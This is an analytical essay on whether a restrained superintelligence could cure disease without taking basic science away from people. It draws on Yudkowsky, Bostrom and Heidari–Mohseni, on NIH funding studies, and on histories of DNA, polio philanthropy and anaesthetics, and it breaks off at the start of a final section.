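# Could a superintelligence cure disease and forecast disasters without taking over basic science?

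## The proposal to leave science to people

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually an artificial one, that far outperforms people at almost everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch interviews Bostrom using a working definition that covers virtually every domain that interests people, including science. Much of the writing on superintelligence is about whether people could control such a system or whether it would kill them. A smaller literature is about what people would do if things went well. If a machine answered scientific questions better and faster than any laboratory, it could in principle leave scientists with nothing to find out.

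Some writers think a well-designed superintelligence would deliberately leave some work to people, even though it would be far more capable than they are at almost everything. Such an AI, called a restrained superintelligence, would still do certain permitted tasks outright. Curing disease would be one, and forecasting disasters is a natural second. Basic science, the research that aims to explain how nature works whether or not the explanation has a use, would be a candidate for the work left to people.

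It may not be possible to divide the work this way. An AI that cures a disease may have to learn the biology behind it, or the cure may reveal that biology. Likewise, an AI that forecasts floods or earthquakes may have to learn climate physics and geology, or its forecasts may reveal them. Spillover here means knowledge that an AI gains or reveals through a permitted task and that settles a question meant for people.

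### Why a superintelligence might hold back

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an early and detailed account of an AI that would defer to people in this way. Yudkowsky started from the view that no programmer is wise enough to write a list of moral rules for a superintelligence. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agree. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a fair sense, Fred wants box B. Extrapolated volition applies this sense of wanting to the whole species and to much harder questions. Where people's wishes conflict, or depend on decisions they have not yet made, the AI would leave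 the options open and wait.

This design can lead the AI to hold back even if no one programs it to. If people would on reflection prefer to work some things out for themselves, the AI will let them, and Yudkowsky guessed that they would. The AI in his 2004 essay sets a few universal background rules, which people would experience as laws of nature, and does not optimize the details of anyone's life. People should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and use them to predict and manipulate their world. Yudkowsky's later post *free to optimize* gives a related reason for restraint, which is that a world is harder for its inhabitants to predict when smarter-than-human gods meddle in it. In the 2004 essay, the AI also keeps its reasoning to itself. "We should invent our own philosophies," Yudkowsky wrote. He worried that if people consulted their wiser selves on every question,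 those wiser selves would know no method other than asking.

That is close to a case for leaving inquiry to people, but it is about philosophy, and the essay also hints at the opposite. Yudkowsky lists present-day practices that a wiser humanity might look back on with horror, including keeping chimpanzees in cages and "not knowing the basic laws of physics". An AI that consulted our better-informed wishes might find that we want to be told those laws. The picture of a few learnable rules was also only a guess about what humanity would choose, and Yudkowsky deliberately kept it out of the AI's starting instructions.

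In the post *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with an objection Soares often hears, that a life without problems would be terrible. An AI that gave everyone everything they asked for could drain the joy and meaning out of life. Soares guesses that a good long-term future leaves people with obstacles to overcome and real decisions that have real consequences, including the chance to fail. Soares thinks the first powerful AIs should do some minimal thing that ends the period of acute danger, and that the design of a good future can wait until nobody is in a hurry.

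Soares does not mention science as one of the obstacles. Bostrom came closer to doing so in an interview that Bi published in March 2025 as *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*. Bi asked whether Bostrom would like to know the answers to the eternal questions of philosophy. Bostrom said he was curious, but that if human lives become extremely long, people might prefer to save some interesting mysteries to solve hundreds or thousands of years later. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he said, comparing a mystery to one of the last few bottles of a vintage champagne, saved for a special occasion.

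In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that this goes well beyond the loss of jobs. Tiny robots could exercise a person's body during sleep, and an AI could edit new knowledge straight into the brain, so even self-improvement would take no effort. One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose", in which the AI designs engaging challenges for people to take on. Bernard Suits's earlier utopia of game players is a related idea.

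Science under a restrained superintelligence might be just another artificial purpose. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, and wholly redundant effort produces none. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Restraint helps somewhat, because a person who makes a discovery that the AI has left unmade does add something. But the person adds only what the AI declined to add, and some scientists would find that hard to forget.

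### The exception for disease and death

All three writers make an exception for sickness and death, without much argument. Yudkowsky's example of a background rule to get rid of is that people age, weaken, lose neurons and die. Soares wants to end "senseless death" and the horrific, irreversible consequences that can follow a brief lapse of judgment. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

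Yudkowsky's theory does give a reason for the exception. He guesses that people's extrapolated wishes are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious, and he describes the AI giving humanity "emergency first aid". Nearly everyone would want a tumour gone, but people might well disagree about whether they want a machine to tell them how life began. An AI that acts only on agreement would then cure the tumour without telling people how life began.

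Bostrom's paper illustrates the medical stakes. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so a year's delay in ending all such deaths would mean some 62 million more deaths. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, compared with about 40 now. If launching a superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The calculation counts only the years of people now alive, and Bostrom leaves other ethical perspectives for later work, so it does not settle what to do. Still, anyone who reasons this way will not delay a cure so that biologists can find it themselves.

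Bostrom's two positions are also in some tension. The case for saving mysteries assumes extremely long lives, since a person with forty years left has little reason to ration mysteries, so the medicine that extends life has to come first. But Bostrom expects that medicine to come from a superintelligence that also speeds up biological research, which would mean solving many of the mysteries that were supposed to be saved.

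Readers who commented on Soares's post made much the same exception. One distinguished problems that people tackle for the sake of the solution from those they tackle for the sake of the problem, and thought no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer forever. Another was content to deprive a handful of researchers of their satisfaction and their Nobel Prize. But the first reader also suspected that a puzzle is more absorbing when something important depends on it. If so, an AI that dealt with disease and disaster would leave people the less absorbing questions, because the least depends on them. As a remedy, that reader suggested an immersive simulation of the search for a cancer cure, but this might be very different from the real search.

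### Heidari and Mohseni on science after AI is better at it

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, offer a different reason for leaving science to people, and a more detailed scheme. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni on philosophy, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume from the start that AI does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. Their scheme relies on scientists to limit what they hand over to AI, rather than on the AI choosing to hold back.

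The paper opens with a thought experiment about an oracle that answers any question correctly. It could provide a vaccine against a new virus, a computer-checkable proof of an old conjecture, or the structure of a protein nobody has imaged. It never explains why its answers are right, and people may be unable to work that out. Heidari and Mohseni think most of us would use the answers, and should. But nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the work if the oracle went away.

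According to Heidari and Mohseni, such a world lacks durable collective human understanding, which is a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, spread across its members and passed on to new ones. It has three parts: people can explain a claim, they can challenge it and if necessary reject it, and they keep the skills to manage without any particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni value this understanding partly for its own sake. They also argue that a society without it cannot notice and repair failures, including those of the AI it relies on, and cannot be said to govern itself.

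From this they derive a test with two requirements. Scientists should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so. Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The second requirement conflicts with Yudkowsky's scheme, or at least with its early stages. Heidari and Mohseni argue by analogy with elections that even an AI that understood human values perfectly should not choose the research questions. If a machine could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction still could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. By the same reasoning, an AI that correctly inferred which mysteries people wish to keep would have skipped the process that gives the choice its authority. Yudkowsky has a partial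 reply, since he aims to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny and expects extrapolation to give way to direct voting as people grow wiser.

For medicine, the most important objection to human-led research is that people would die waiting for cures that AI could have found years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni make four replies. First, their framework governs which findings enter the scientific record as understood, and does not restrict the technologies that society may use. A treatment that works in clinical trials can go to patients while researchers try to find out why it works, as happened with general anaesthesia and lithium. Second, using what nobody understands is risky, because people cannot foresee or correct its consequences. Third, in the extreme case, human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems that people rely on. Fourth, they concede that under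 extreme urgency speed may matter more than understanding, even in how researchers do the work. They accept that a trade-off remains, because time and money spent explaining a treatment that already works could have gone towards finding another one.

The argument depends mostly on the first reply, which distinguishes verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim that someone has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. Heidari and Mohseni propose rules for handling findings that are verified but not understood. Under these rules, papers should state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and should acknowledge when an argument relies on a result that nobody can explain. Funders and institutions should pay for and credit the work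 of turning verified findings into understood ones. They should give priority to findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, findings that much else depends on, and findings that bear on what people should decide.

A patient can therefore take a drug that is verified and not yet understood without any breach of the rules. The rules bend only when the research itself skips understanding, for instance when scientists leave both the experiments and their interpretation to an AI because a faster result would save many lives. For this Heidari and Mohseni create an urgent-need track with four conditions:

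- The stakes are exceptional.
- The affected public and its institutions, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
- Those who suspend the requirement disclose that they have done so.
- The results get priority for later understanding.

Even then, people keep the authority to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

It is unclear how often this track would be used, because Heidari and Mohseni do not say how bad a disease has to be before the stakes count as exceptional. Given Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, cancer, heart disease and dementia all have a good claim, and if they all qualify, a large part of biomedical research would fall under the exception. There is also a practical gap, because the recommendations address the scientific community, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that the companies building AI systems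 are not bound by its norms in the same way.

### What "solved" can mean

The two lines of thought value different things, which is easy to miss because "solved" can mean three things. It can mean that the machine has the answer but has not shared it. It can mean that the answer is public, so anyone can look it up, perhaps with a proof or a clinical trial behind it, though possibly no person can explain it. Or it can mean that people understand the answer, in Heidari and Mohseni's sense that they can explain, defend and contest it.

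In Bostrom's view, a mystery survives until the machine publishes the answer. Heidari and Mohseni see publication as harmless in itself. They consider a correct AI-found result potential progress, which becomes actual progress once people can explain it and build on it. In their view, the loss occurs if people never reach that point or lose the skills to do so.

Suppose an AI practises withholding, which means using a result while keeping it, or the reasoning behind it, unpublished. It treats a disease but doesn't reveal the cause, so that biologists can have the satisfaction of finding it. This would please someone who wants mysteries left to solve, but Heidari and Mohseni would have reason to object, since a community trying to understand the treatment would have less to go on. An AI that published everything with superb explanations could satisfy them, provided people remained able to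 criticize the explanations and do the work themselves, but it would leave no mysteries in Bostrom's cellar. So whether a permitted task has spoiled basic science depends on which of the three situations one objects to.

### Six routes of spillover, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease

A permitted task can take a basic question away from people in at least six ways.

1. *Knowledge the task requires.* The AI has to answer the question in order to do the job.
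2. *Clues in the product.* People study the finished cure or forecast and work backwards.
3. *Instruments and data.* The job calls for new measurements, which also serve basic research.
4. *Reasons that must be given.* Doctors, patients or officials will not act, or cannot act safely, without an explanation.
5. *The news that an answer exists.* Hearing that something is possible tells researchers which ideas to pursue and which to drop.
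6. *Loss of the motive to search.* With the practical problem gone, the money and the recruits go elsewhere.

The last of these reveals no knowledge, but it belongs on the list because people can lose the chance to answer a question themselves by ceasing to work on it as well as by learning the answer.

Suppose people ask a restrained superintelligence to cure Alzheimer's disease but leave the biology of memory to them. Bostrom imagines a cure that regrows the patient's lost neurons. To do that, the AI would probably have to know which cells die and what kills them, or the new ones would die too. It would also have to know how a young neuron finds its place in an old brain. Bringing back lost memories as well would require far more knowledge. In the conversation with Bi, Bostrom said that downloading a skill into a brain would require reading the present state of up to trillions of synapses,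 interpreting what they encode, and changing them without disturbing what is already there. Restoring a memory would require much of the same knowledge, and how synapses encode what a person knows is one of the most basic questions in neuroscience. A cure that only halted the disease might require far less. The AI might find it by testing millions of compounds on cell cultures and keeping the one that worked, perhaps without any theory of why it worked.

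Suppose the AI hands over an Alzheimer's drug without explaining how it works. Chemists can determine what the molecule is, and biologists can look for the proteins it binds to. Two proteins, amyloid-beta and tau, build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and researchers have argued for decades over whether amyloid starts the damage. If the drug acts on amyloid alone and patients recover, that largely settles the argument. It is less clear in this case that the AI has taken anything from people, because the biologists worked out the answer themselves, with the drug as a very good hint.

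Doctors also need to find patients for the treatment, ideally before symptoms appear. So the AI designs a blood test and a scanner that can follow single neurons in a living brain, and within some years there are records of millions of brains, sick and healthy. The records are made for medicine, but a laboratory that studies memory would badly want them too, and refusing access would be hard to defend if the same records help doctors spot side effects.

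Suppose a few patients get worse on the AI's drug. Clinical trials can show that a drug works on average without explaining how it works, but a doctor with a deteriorating patient wants to know why, and whether the next patient is at risk. The AI can explain, which means doing the biology it was supposed to leave to people, or it can make the decision itself and ask the doctor to trust it. Yudkowsky wants a world whose rules people can understand and manipulate, which favours an explanation. Heidari and Mohseni would make the drug a high priority for human researchers to explain, since its failure would be very harmful, but the patient would have to wait for their findings.

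Some information would get out even if the superintelligence withheld its scientific findings. If it announced that a single drug reverses Alzheimer's disease, without giving the formula, researchers would learn that at least some of the damage is reversible and that one intervention can be enough. Theories that ruled this out would quickly lose their supporters. The remaining work would also feel different, because everyone would know, or strongly suspect, that the machine already had the answer.

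Some of the remaining work might stop. Much of the money for research on amyloid and tau comes from governments and charities that want to end the disease. Once there is a cure, researchers who want grants to study how amyloid damages a neuron could appeal only to curiosity. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for this research anyway, as the work of turning a verified finding into an understood one. Funders may not agree to do so for a disease that people no longer fear.

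An invented example makes it hard to judge how strong each of these effects would be. A dementia cure found by blind search and one derived from a full theory of memory could both cure patients, but the theory would leave neuroscientists much less to discover about memory. Which kind of cure is more likely depends partly on how closely medicine and basic research are connected in practice.

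## How often medical and basic research lead to each other

The standard argument for spending public money on basic research comes from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War. In July 1945 he sent the president *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report since reissued by the US National Science Foundation (NSF, 2023). Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends" and that it yields general knowledge of nature. He called this knowledge scientific capital, a fund that applied researchers draw on to make drugs, weapons and new products. He thought nobody could predict which basic work would matter. Progress against cancer or heart disease would probably come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps to the surprise of the people who made them. So he wanted the government to support all of medicine and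 its underlying sciences, and he guessed that medical schools and universities could eventually make good use of $20 million a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), now the main US funder of this work, had roughly $48 billion in 2025, more than a hundred times Bush's figure even after inflation, according to the budget given in *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), a report from the think tank ITIF.

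The sick would have to wait for human biologists if a restrained superintelligence only turned people's basic research into cures, as Bush's picture seems to suggest it could. The exception for disease was supposed to prevent that wait, and an AI trying to find cures quickly would do the basic research itself.

The political scientist Donald Stokes objects that Bush set understanding and usefulness against each other when many scientists want both. His talk *Completing the Bush Model* sets out this argument, which comes from his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. Stokes asks separately whether a researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he worked out the structure of the atom. Thomas Edison wanted commercial lighting and gave his staff no time to think about what their findings meant. Louis Pasteur laid out a new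 branch of science while working on spoiled milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. According to Stokes, all of the mature Pasteur's studies were applied.

Stokes also thought that technology gives science new things to explain. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made at General Electric. No scientist had seen such surfaces until industry produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and his work was also the basis for General Electric's patents.

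Of the two accounts, Stokes's is harder to reconcile with the proposal to leave science to people. Pasteur's work on rabies was a single body of research, so an AI could not have done the medical half and left the rest to people. The proposal therefore depends a good deal on how much medical research is similarly inseparable from basic science.

### Following the grants

A company's application for a drug patent lists earlier work, often including scientific papers, which usually name the grants that funded them. Li et al. (2017) used these links to trace 365,380 NIH grants, nearly all that the agency awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led to a patent that directly acknowledged the grant, and universities and hospitals held most of those patents. But 31% produced research that a company's patent later cited. Under 1% of the grants were directly acknowledged in a patent on a drug that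 reached the market, and about 5% produced research that such a patent cited.

Li et al. then compared basic grants with applied ones, drawing the line in several ways because specialists disagree about where it falls. In one version, a grant counted as disease-oriented if software that assigns standard medical keywords found a disease in its abstract, which it did for half the grants. Company patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. Whether the research was about patients made almost no difference. Among grants that weren't disease-oriented, those for work on simple organisms were nearly as likely to be cited as those for work on complex ones. This is only modest support for Bush, since Li et al. found little sign that basic grants did better than applied ones.

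A trail of citations can't show that the money caused the patents, because an agency may favour fields that are about to flourish anyway. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem by using NIH's funding rules. Reviewers score each application, and each NIH institute then funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Near the cutoff, success is close to luck. If a research area, such as cell signalling in cancer, has ten applications near the cutoff, about five should be funded. If seven are funded, the area has received a windfall. The economists compared patenting in areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

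The study's preferred estimate is that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The standard error is about 1.4, so the true figure could be close to zero or above five. A simpler comparison that ignored windfalls gave a somewhat higher and much more precise estimate.

Many of the extra patents were for other diseases. Estimated separately, the gain was 1.4 patents in the disease area the money was meant for and 2.2 in other areas. (These don't add up to 2.7, another sign that the estimates are rough.) Azoulay and colleagues point out that the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people who study ageing or tissue regrowth. That study would produce general-purpose knowledge, which serves many ends at once. An AI that learned enough about cell division to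 cure cancer would have learned much of what an embryologist wants to know.

The connection is weaker in some fields. About 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from over 60% of the grants made by the infectious-disease institute, but from only 20% of those made by the mental-health institute. Azoulay and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of the institutes, since innovation is easier in some areas than in others. The lower figure may only reflect how little mental illness anyone has cured so far. The AI would have to cure it, so the figure may not reassure someone who wants to keep the mind as a subject for human researchers.

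In September 2025, when the White House was proposing to cut the NIH budget by 40%, Azoulay, Li, Bhaven Sampat and the economist Matt Clancy published a study of what such a cut would have meant in the past. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used old review scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants from 1980 to 2007, then looked for new drugs linked to them. According to Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*, 557 drugs were approved between 2000 and 2023. The developers of 286 (51%) cited research from those grants, but only 65 drugs (12%) had strong links to it. Developers might well have managed without a paper they cited, so the 12% is probably the better guide to what patients would have missed.

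Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did the broadest of these studies in 2017, covering 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers from every field. They measured each paper's distance from technology in citations. If a patent cites a paper, the paper is one step away, and any earlier paper it cites is at most two steps away. According to Kellogg Insight, they could connect 80% of papers with at least one citation to a later patent, far more than Jones had expected. The typical distance was two to four steps. A patent four steps from a paper may depend on it very little, because scientists also cite papers for background or out of courtesy, and a short chain of citations in such a dense network can join papers that have little to do with each other.

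All of these studies follow knowledge from the laboratory to the product. To assess the restrained superintelligence, we also need to know how often an attempt to cure something leads to a discovery about something else. Patents are of little use for measuring that. The closest large measurement is *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024). According to Horizons' *Unexpected discoveries*, the researchers compared more than 1.2 million articles with over 90,000 NIH funding applications from 2008 to 2016, using categories for diseases and research topics. In a preprint of the work, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2023) reported that 70% of the articles fell into at least one category that their grant did not, or 58% after allowing for similar categories. This happened less often in disease-oriented and clinical research than in other research.

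That is mildly good news for the proposal, but a result in an unexpected category isn't always a surprise. A reviewer at Jotwell, discussing an earlier study by Sampat, noted that some NIH institutes fund basic research on purpose, so results that help with a different disease may be what they hoped for. The categories also don't measure importance, so a minor observation about a second disease counts as much as the discovery of what genes are made of.

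### From pneumonia to DNA

That discovery came out of medical research. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute's hospital, reported that DNA can carry an inherited trait from one bacterium to another. Avery had studied the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, for about thirty years, at first to help develop serums for patients. Dangerous strains have a sugary capsule, missing from harmless strains, that protects them from the immune system. In 1928 Fred Griffith, a medical officer at Britain's health ministry, had injected mice with a mixture of live harmless bacteria and dead dangerous ones. Many of the mice died, and Griffith found live bacteria with capsules in their blood. Something from the dead cells had changed the living ones, and their descendants inherited the change.

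To identify the substance, Avery's group purified it until one part in 600 million was enough to transform the bacteria, and then tried to destroy it with enzymes. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA had no effect, but enzymes that break down DNA stopped the transformation. Most biologists had expected genes to be made of protein, and some suspected that a trace of protein had survived in the samples. An experiment with viruses in 1952 convinced most of the doubters.

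The result is a good example of medicine leading to basic science, but pneumonia patients didn't need it. Sulfa drugs had largely replaced serums before Avery's group published, and penicillin soon followed. The group kept going because the question had become interesting and a private institute was willing to pay. A superintelligence that had to cure pneumonia in 1940 could have stopped at penicillin and left the chemistry of genes alone. So at least some of the discoveries that came out of medicine were the result of curiosity and weren't needed for a cure.

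### If the machine doesn't publish

Avery knew of Griffith's mice because Griffith had published, and drug companies cite NIH-funded papers because they can read them. If an AI withheld its findings, biologists would have no paper to read, and there might be no patent listing its sources. The 31% and 80% figures come from people who publish and read each other's work, so they don't apply to an AI that doesn't publish. Secrecy also harms later inventors, as the history of secret patents shows.

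The grant studies are most relevant to one of the six routes by which a permitted task can take a question from people, the knowledge that the task requires. If companies keep citing basic biology, making drugs probably requires a good deal of it. It is much less clear whether making drugs requires *new* biology. A company may rely on a twenty-year-old paper about cell division, which people already had. An AI that had read the whole literature might find many cures in it without discovering anything fundamental. The human researchers at these companies could also test only so many compounds and needed some theory to choose between them. A blind search like the one imagined for Alzheimer's disease might need less theory.

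Silence would do nothing, however, to preserve the motive for research. Everyone would notice that the disease had gone.

### The polio charity after the vaccine

Something like this happened, on a small scale, to the charity that beat polio in the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, collected small gifts from tens of millions of people, who kept giving because the disease frightened them. In 1944 alone there were 19,029 US cases and 1,433 deaths, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the charity's budget rose from $3 million in 1940 to more than $50 million in 1953, when it spent 25 times as much on polio as NIH did.

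A polio vaccine required basic virology because for years nobody had a good way to grow the virus in the laboratory. John Enders and two colleagues at Harvard Medical School solved that problem in 1949. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that the charity's grants covered viruses, cell biology and disorders of the nervous system. Some of the money went to research far removed from polio. Little Rock Family's *Timeline* lists James Watson as a grantee in 1953, the year he and Francis Crick worked out the double-helix structure of DNA.

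Basil O'Connor, who ran the charity, saw the difficulty early. In 1951, when Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors, saying "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete." He hired Melvin Glasser to plan for the charity's future. Glasser commissioned opinion polls, drew up 28 criteria for a new cause and found 16 health problems that needed urgent attention. When the charity announced in April 1955 that Salk's vaccine worked, it was about as well prepared as an organization could be.

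Contributions fell anyway for ten years, and by 1959 the local chapters in half the states were insolvent. In 1958 O'Connor announced a broad new mission that included arthritis, birth defects, viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system, but it attracted little public support. Donations rose again only in 1965, when the charity narrowed its mission to birth defects. According to Baghdady and Maddock, donations did not return to their 1954 high of $64 million until the 1980s. By the middle of that decade consumer prices were about four times as high as in 1954, so donations took even longer to recover after adjusting for inflation.

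Basic research fared better than one might expect, because the people who already ran a research organization wanted to keep it going. In 1960 the charity, now called March of Dimes, stopped paying polio patients' medical bills, but O'Connor made its chapters send a quarter of their net campaign income to a research fund and committed the charity to helping build the Salk Institute in California. By its own account, the charity went on to fund genetics and a series of workshops on mapping human genes.

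But they found it by offering the public another disease. Glasser had 16 health problems to choose from, and the one he chose had to threaten people in every region and at every level of society. If a superintelligence had already cured everything, there would be no health problems left to choose from.

### Who would pay for biology without disease?

Azoulay and colleagues describe most NIH funding as basic research, with about a third going to clinical work, so the NIH spends tens of billions of dollars a year on basic biology in the hope of improving health. The National Science Foundation, which doesn't ask biologists to work on a disease, has spent less than $1 billion a year on its biology directorate in recent years.

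Still, governments do pay for research with no expected practical use. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, and European countries spend more than a billion Swiss francs a year on the particle physics laboratory CERN. In 1969 a senator asked the physicist Robert Wilson what a proposed accelerator would do for national security. Wilson said that it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to help make it worth defending". Congress funded the accelerator.

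Astronomers and physicists have also benefited from other people's practical hopes. Stokes recalls that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American budgets rose sharply for almost every branch of science, because people believed that pure research would lead to the next technological surprise. In 1993, with the Cold War over, Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator in Texas after spending some $2 billion on it. It's hard to know how much money pure research would get if people funded it only out of curiosity.

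This forecast is very uncertain, but human biology might end up about as well funded as astronomy is now. That would be a steep fall from a very high starting point, and many laboratories would close. A society that a superintelligence had made rich could afford to be more generous, and people may well be more curious about their own bodies than about distant galaxies. Without disease, biologists would also have no more patients to learn from, though no decent researcher would want people to be ill for that reason. Much of what neuroscientists know about memory, for example, began with Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting new memories after surgeons removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy.

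## Anaesthetics and lithium, which worked before they were explained

Some of the most useful treatments in medicine came into use long before anyone knew how they worked. Surgeons used general anaesthesia for more than a century without understanding its mechanism, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without understanding how it works. Heidari and Mohseni chose these two examples because they are findings that were verified before they were understood. If an AI could treat every disease without explaining why the treatments work, it might be able to leave the underlying biology to people.

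### How ether and lithium came into use

In January 1845 the American dentist Horace Wells tried to show an audience in Boston that nitrous oxide makes tooth extraction painless, but the patient cried out. *Molecular and Integrative Physiological Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia* explains that nitrous oxide is too weak to produce general anaesthesia on its own. Wells's former partner William Morton turned to ether. On 16 October 1846 he put a patient to sleep at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon removed a tumour from the patient's neck, and within months surgeons in Europe were using ether too. Nobody yet knew that the brain consists of separate nerve cells, which Santiago Ramón y Cajal showed some forty years later.

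John Cade, a psychiatrist near Melbourne, discovered that lithium treats mania while testing a theory that was probably wrong. He suspected that a poison in the body causes mania, and injected guinea pigs with patients' urine to look for it. One candidate was uric acid, which hardly dissolves in water, so Cade used its lithium salt, which dissolves better. The guinea pigs became lethargic, and so did others that got lithium without the uric acid. They may just have been ill from too much lithium. Cade took lithium himself to see whether it was safe, then gave it to ten patients with mania, and in 1949 he reported that all ten had improved. His first patient, who had been manic for five years, went home, stopped taking the drug and relapsed. He started again and died of lithium poisoning in 1950. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou tested lithium more rigorously in 1954, and American regulators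 approved it for mania in 1970.

### The Meyer–Overton rule

The first good clue to how anaesthetics work came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that the substances that dissolve best in olive oil are also the most potent anaesthetics.

Anaesthetists now state the dose of a gas as its minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't move in response to a painful stimulus. The lower the MAC, the more potent the gas. Solubility in oil is given by the oil/gas partition coefficient, which is 65 for a gas that settles at 65 times the concentration in oil that it has in the air above. The Meyer–Overton rule is that MAC multiplied by this coefficient is roughly the same for every anaesthetic. The table uses Lee's human figures from *Pharmacology- Inhalant Anesthetics*, with MAC converted from a percentage to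 a fraction before multiplying.

| Anaesthetic | MAC (%) | Oil/gas coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 105 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| Ether | 1.92 | 65 | 1.25 |
| Isoflurane | 1.15 | 97 | 1.12 |
| Halothane | 0.75 | 220 | 1.65 |

Halothane is 140 times as potent as nitrous oxide, yet the largest product in the table is only about one and a half times the smallest. Nitrous oxide's MAC of 105% also explains why Wells's demonstration in Boston failed, since even the pure gas at normal pressure is only 100%. Chloroform is an exception to the rule, with a product of 3.1, about twice what it should be.

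The rule can also predict the dose of an untested gas. The average product in the table is 1.37, and the newer anaesthetic desflurane has an oil/gas coefficient of 18.7. Dividing the first number by the second gives a predicted MAC of 7.3%, and the measured value is 5.7%. That is a good estimate given that it uses only the gas's solubility in oil and no knowledge of the brain.

### Why the rule misled people about the cause

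The product in the last column is proportional to how much anaesthetic the oil contains when patients stop responding. If that amount is the same for every gas, anaesthetics may work by dissolving in something oily, such as the fatty membrane that every nerve cell has. In a later version of the theory, the dissolved molecules made the membrane swell, which disturbed the cell's signals. *General Anesthetics* (Čižmáriková, Habala and Valentová, 2025) describes other evidence for this version. High pressure reverses anaesthesia, as though it squeezed the membrane back into shape, and the effects of two gases given together add up.

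Nicholas Franks and William Lieb tested whether the fat was necessary. In *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984), they reported experiments on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, purified so that no membrane was present. The concentration of anaesthetic that halved the enzyme's activity was almost exactly the concentration that anaesthetizes animals, for gases, alcohols, ethers and other compounds whose potencies ranged over a factor of 100,000. The anaesthetics were competing with luciferin, the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, for a site on the protein that could hold one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one.

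A protein can have an oily pocket, where a molecule that dissolves well in olive oil will also tend to settle. Potency would therefore track solubility in oil whether anaesthetics act on fat or on proteins, so more evidence of that correlation could not have shown which one they act on. The luciferase result showed that a protein could be the target, but it didn't settle the question either, because human brains contain no luciferase.

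To decide, researchers needed cases in which the two theories made different predictions. Some anaesthetics come in two mirror-image forms, which dissolve in fat equally well but may fit a protein differently. Čižmáriková and colleagues report that the two forms of isoflurane disrupt fatty membranes equally, but that one is about twice as effective on certain proteins in the nerve cells of molluscs. Results in live animals were mixed, with one group finding that form 53% more potent in rats and another finding no difference in MAC. The evidence from etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, is clearer, because one form is about five times as potent as the other though both disrupt membranes equally. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* also describes compounds that dissolve well in oil, and so should be decent anaesthetics, but have little or no effect. In *Molecular and cellular mechanisms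 of general anaesthesia*, Franks and Lieb (1994) considered it clear that anaesthetics act directly on proteins.

### What researchers know now

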